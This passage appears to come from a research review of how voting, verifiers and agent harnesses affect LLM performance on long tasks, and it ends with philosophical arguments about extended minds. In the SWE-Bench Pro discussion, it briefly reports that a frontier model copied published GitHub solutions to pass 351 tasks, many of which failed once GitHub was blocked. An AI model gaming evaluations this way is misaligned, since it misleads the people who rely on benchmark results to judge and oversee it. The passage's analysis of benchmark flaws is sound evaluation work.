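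The model therefore never sees its earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026) explains that discarding the history stops errors in the text from building up, and so also prevents self-conditioning.

Fresh starts alone would not be enough for a million moves, so MAKER also uses voting. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

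1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a slightly larger lead in the vote raises the chance of success from near zero to near one. This works only if the model produces the right move more often than any wrong one in every position. If it usually makes the same mistake in some position, voting will select that mistake. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding badly formatted answers, because Meyerson and colleagues regard bad formatting as a sign that the reasoning may be wrong too.

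Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this. Their success suggests that the failures at eight disks had little to do with the difficulty of single moves. It doesn't show that a model can keep to a plan over a million moves, because MAKER never requires a model to do that. Meyerson and colleagues say that their work is about execution and that they assume someone has already decided what counts as a step.

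The three ways of solving the puzzle divide the work like this:

| Method | Source of the plan | Where the position is kept | What makes the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out every move | The model | The model's text | The model |
| Writing a program | The model, perhaps from memory | The computer's memory | The computer |
| MAKER | Largely the people who designed the steps | The program that runs the model | The model, with a vote on each move |

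A few lines of code could make the puzzle's million moves, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They use a language model to test whether systems built on one can work reliably over very long tasks. Few real tasks divide so neatly into steps, and the paper leaves open how a system could find a good division by itself.

### Votes and verifiers

A vote measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is correct. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues instead for checking answers with a separate program, called a verifier. In his proposal, the model suggests a complete plan and the verifier checks it against the rules. If the plan fails, the verifier reports the errors and the model tries again. A reliable verifier guarantees that any plan it accepts is correct, whether the model reasoned, remembered or guessed.

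If a verifier checks 20 attempts by a model that is right 10% of the time, it accepts a correct answer in 88% of cases, even if a vote would always pick the same wrong answer.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the verifier can be a short program that plays through the moves, rejects illegal ones and checks where the disks end up. It needs the rules of the puzzle but no plan, so the model still has to produce the plan.

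A verifier can't make up for a model that almost never succeeds. If each move is right 98.3% of the time, a complete solution for eight disks takes about 83 attempts on average, and one for ten disks takes about 50 million. Reporting the errors to the model may help it repair a plan instead of starting again. Checking every move would catch illegal moves early, but a legal move in the wrong direction would pass unless the verifier already had the solution.

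Many tasks also have no reliable verifier. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) criticizes a version of power sampling that adds a score from an outside model, because adding the score limits the method to tasks where someone can check the answers. Tests can check much of what a computer program does, but no comparable test can check whether an essay is sound or a forecast is sensible.

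## Dividing an agent's score between model and harness

The ARC-AGI-3 tests compared two models in two kinds of harness, and changing either the model or the harness changed the score. Larger studies use the same crossed design, scoring several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks. Researchers can then compare different models in the same harness, or the same model in different harnesses.

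Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. One set was 63 command-line jobs from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
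| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 points in PI. Each pairing of model and harness had one scored attempt per task, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore be due to chance, but its deficit in PI is almost certainly too large for that. *When Agents Fail* (2026), another study that crossed models with harnesses, also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

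### Why the model has no fixed share

Suppose an old and a new model each run in a plain and a rich harness, with these invented scores:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 80 |

Upgrading both the model and the harness raises the score from 20 to 80, a gain of 60 points. Upgrading the model first adds 20 points, and the harness then adds 40. Upgrading the harness first adds 10, and the model then adds 50. The model's share of the gain is a third or five sixths, depending on the order, and both calculations are correct. The two shares would match only if the new model scored 50 in the new harness, which is the original 20 plus the separate gains of 20 and 10. The extra 30 points come from combining the upgrades, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

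Averaging the two orders gives the model 35 points. That number isn't a fact about the model, though averaging might be a fair way to divide a bonus between two engineers. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar objection in 1974 to dividing a trait between genes and environment.

Researchers usually divide the variation in the whole table instead. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

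score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is how far model m's average lies above or below it, and βₕ is the same for harness h. The interaction γₘₕ is how far the pairing's average differs from the sum of those three, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring each part and summing the squares over the whole table splits the total variance exactly if every pairing has the same number of runs.

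In the invented table, this gives the model 59%, the harness 30% and the interaction 11%. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

### A gap of 9.5 points and a share of 0.3%

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when similar frontier models do long tasks. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and solved 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The six leading models in SEAL were within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness made about twice as much difference as changing the model.

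*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a study of a repaired version of the same benchmark, seems to find the opposite. It tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and attributes 31.7% of the variance to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the harness and 0.36% to the interaction between model and harness. The other 65% is variation between attempts that these factors don't explain.

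These results are compatible, because the first is a difference between averages and the second is a share of the variation among single attempts. An attempt either succeeds or fails, and most of that variation comes from how hard the task is and from chance. If half of all attempts succeeded 45.9% of the time and the other half 55.4% of the time, the harness's share of the variance would be

0.0475² / 0.25 ≈ 0.9%

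where 0.0475 is half the gap and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result with even odds. A difference large enough to rearrange a leaderboard can therefore be less than 1% of the variance. Leaving out the task and the unexplained part turns Dan and colleagues' figures into 80% for the model, 9% for the harness and 11% for the interaction.

The harnesses also could make little difference to the scores, because the models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks. The best and worst harnesses were less than 2 points apart for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 7.5 points apart for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

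Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, published the 45.9% and 55.4% scores on a leaderboard page in March 2026. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two runs may have differed in more than the harness.

The tasks also had serious faults, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731. In some, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the instructions. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 OpenAI report that they cite, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A test that rejects correct programs probably hurts every system, but leaked answers can favour a harness with internet access. One frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and only 237 of those results held up with GitHub blocked. It is unclear whether anything like this affected the 55.4%.

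The older SWE-bench has similar problems. Aleithan and colleagues audited it and found that the task description gave away the answer in about a third of the successful solutions (cited in Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). In nearly another third, the tests were too weak to show that the solution was correct.

### Choosing what to compare

A variance share may depend mostly on how different the chosen models and harnesses are. Two further studies help to test this explanation.

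In the first study, *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave agents the work of junior investment bankers, such as building financial models and slide decks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three general-purpose harnesses. Claude scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT between 54.5 and 56.7. The harness hardly affected quality, although GPT took about 80% longer in the slowest one.

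The second is a controlled experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built three deliberately different harnesses. The simplest had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the history, and the fullest had all three. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models, though they don't claim this ratio is universal.

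The shares below are calculated from the average scores in these studies and leave out differences between tasks. The last column gives the largest score gap between the best and worst harness for any one model.

| Comparison | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% | 7.5 points |
| Investment banking | 2 × 3 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 2.2 points |
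| Terminal-Bench 4, all five models | 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 27.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Claude and GPT only | 2 × 4 | 42% | 13% | 46% | 27.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Claude and GLM only | 2 × 4 | 1% | 68% | 31% | 27.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified sample | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% | 13.0 points |

The three Terminal-Bench rows are the best test of this explanation because they use the same runs and differ only in which models they include. With all five models, the model's share is 88%, because DeepSeek and Kimi did much worse than the others. With only Claude and GLM, whose averages were nearly the same, it is 1%. Claude's scores and the harness's 27-point effect on them are the same in both rows. The explanation holds up well here, although the interaction column also contains some luck, since these are single runs.

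Shares also don't show the size of an effect in points. The first two rows have almost identical shares, but the largest harness effect is 7.5 points in one and 2.2 in the other.

On public leaderboards, both the model and the harness make a large difference to an agent's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. For the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the Codex CLI harness raised the score from 49.6% to 82.2%. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, ranging from 58.0% in the Claude Code harness to 79.8% in ForgeCode. These figures are observational, because teams choose their own settings and submit their own results. The gap between best and worst can also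 only grow as more teams take part.

Studies that compare ranges have the same difficulty. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses, but it tested eight models and only four harnesses. In Claw-SWE-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026).

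Weaker models may depend more on their harness. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, built a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop. One model with about 2 billion weights scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In the rivals, 53 of this model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although each had at least 90 minutes available. The size of the gap deserves some caution because Wang and Huang designed Mingbird. In a more controlled test, switching off most of the checks that Mingbird makes before it accepts a task as finished lowered the score by 0.152 on tasks not used in designing the harness.

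*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested each of ten models with seven harnesses, only partly supports the pattern that stronger models vary less between harnesses. The correlation between a model's strength and its variation was −0.73 on one measure of success, but +0.16, close to none, on the rate of perfect scores.

### Malformed calls and commands that never return

Records of individual runs can show what caused an interaction between model and harness, which the scores alone do not. Li and colleagues found that OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

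PI's weakness is that it sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on their last command. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits and did best in PI on two of the three sets of tasks. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three, which Li and colleagues attribute to that harness catching more of Kimi's mistakes.

It's hard to say whether the model or the harness caused Kimi's failures in OpenHands. The run would have continued if Kimi had sent a valid command or if OpenHands had tolerated an invalid one. Since either change alone would have prevented the failure, the blame can't be split into a model share and a harness share that add up to the whole. Splitting credit for a success has the same problem.

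Some harnesses help one model and harm another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fitted a statistical model to results on GAIA, a test for general assistants. In one of its analyses, a harness had an effect of +1.285 on the reference model. The interaction term for Claude Haiku was −2.129, so the harness's net effect on that model was −0.844.

### Handing decisions back to the model

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which decisions each of them makes for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changed this directly. Their agents collect trade records from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows. The tools stay the same, but the harness gives the model more or less of the work:

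1. At level 0, the harness retries after errors, turns the pages, removes duplicates and submits the result. The model only fills in a template.
2. At level 1, the harness turns the pages and writes the file. The model decides whether to retry or skip after an error.
3. At level 2, the model does all of this itself.

At level 0, seven models from three providers submitted identical files, so the score did not depend on which model was running. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model had scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for both Kimi and Claude. At level 2, on the same task, four of the seven models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

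These scores come from a new program that compares the records with the correct ones. The original program mostly checked the format and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, so it would have hidden some of the differences even at level 2.

Level 1 was uninformative because the models chose to retry every time in 120 runs. The drawback of Level 2 is that it requires the model to copy out the whole set of records. Llama sometimes collected most of the rows but then submitted an empty file, so its score of zero reflects a clerical failure at least as much as poor judgement. Even so, this experiment explains more than a variance share does, because it identifies the work that moved from the software to the model.

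### Whose reasoning is it?

None of these studies can settle whether an agent's notes are part of what reasons. Philosophers argued about where to draw the line between a reasoner and what surrounds it long before language models existed. Gorinova and colleagues treat the whole system as the thing to measure, since that is what people use. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for people who deploy agents, but point out that anyone comparing models has to separate the model from the harness.

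In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese and that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

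The systems reply, which Searle discussed in the same paper, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say the man could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, just as a computer can run a program whose abilities don't belong to the processor.

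If Searle is right, a model doesn't understand its task with or without a notebook, because the notebook only adds more symbols. But his argument is about understanding, and he could accept that the system calculates correctly. According to the systems reply, the notebook is as much a part of the system as the weights, so asking what the model alone understands may be as misplaced as asking what the man in Searle's Chinese room understands.

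The reply is less helpful for assigning credit. In Schuurmans's proof, the model and outside memory together could carry out any computation, but the model contributed very little of that ability.

Bender and Koller applied a related thought experiment to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). An octopus taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages from the patterns alone. When one of them needs help with an unfamiliar emergency, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning from it. Their argument is about what training can teach, so giving the octopus a notebook of old messages wouldn't help.

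In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's memory can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They require that the notebook is reliably available, that Otto can easily get the information from it, and that he trusts the information without checking. They also suggest that he must have endorsed the information earlier, but are less sure about this condition.

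A model's notes in the context window meet the first three conditions fairly well, since every forward pass can draw on them. A file that the model has to search for is less like Otto's notebook. Notes that a harness has shortened or another agent has edited may fail the last condition. Otto also has a mind before he opens the notebook, but a model keeps only its weights between runs, so it is unclear whether it already has a mind for the notes to extend.

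Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats AI tools as possible extensions of the people who use them, with the model in the place of the notebook. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) asks whether a user is talking to the model, to a running copy of it or to something tied to the conversation. If the last answer is right, the stored text may be part of what makes the speaker the same from one message to the next.

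Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that being connected to a process is different from being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms and switches off the heater. The strip and the heater affect each other constantly, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. In the same way, they argue, Otto's constant use of his notebook doesn't make the notebook part of his thinking. They also point out that human memory has patterns that notebooks lack, such as the tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

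On this view, if an agent fails without its notes, that shows only that it needs them. To count the notes as part of its reasoning, we would first have to say what makes a process reasoning. Adams and Aizawa propose that reasoning must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on someone else's interpretation. Ink in a notebook gets its meaning from its readers, so it doesn't meet this condition. A model's activations might not meet it either, since people disagree about whether activations mean anything apart from what people read into them. The objection can therefore exclude the notebook without showing that the model itself reasons.
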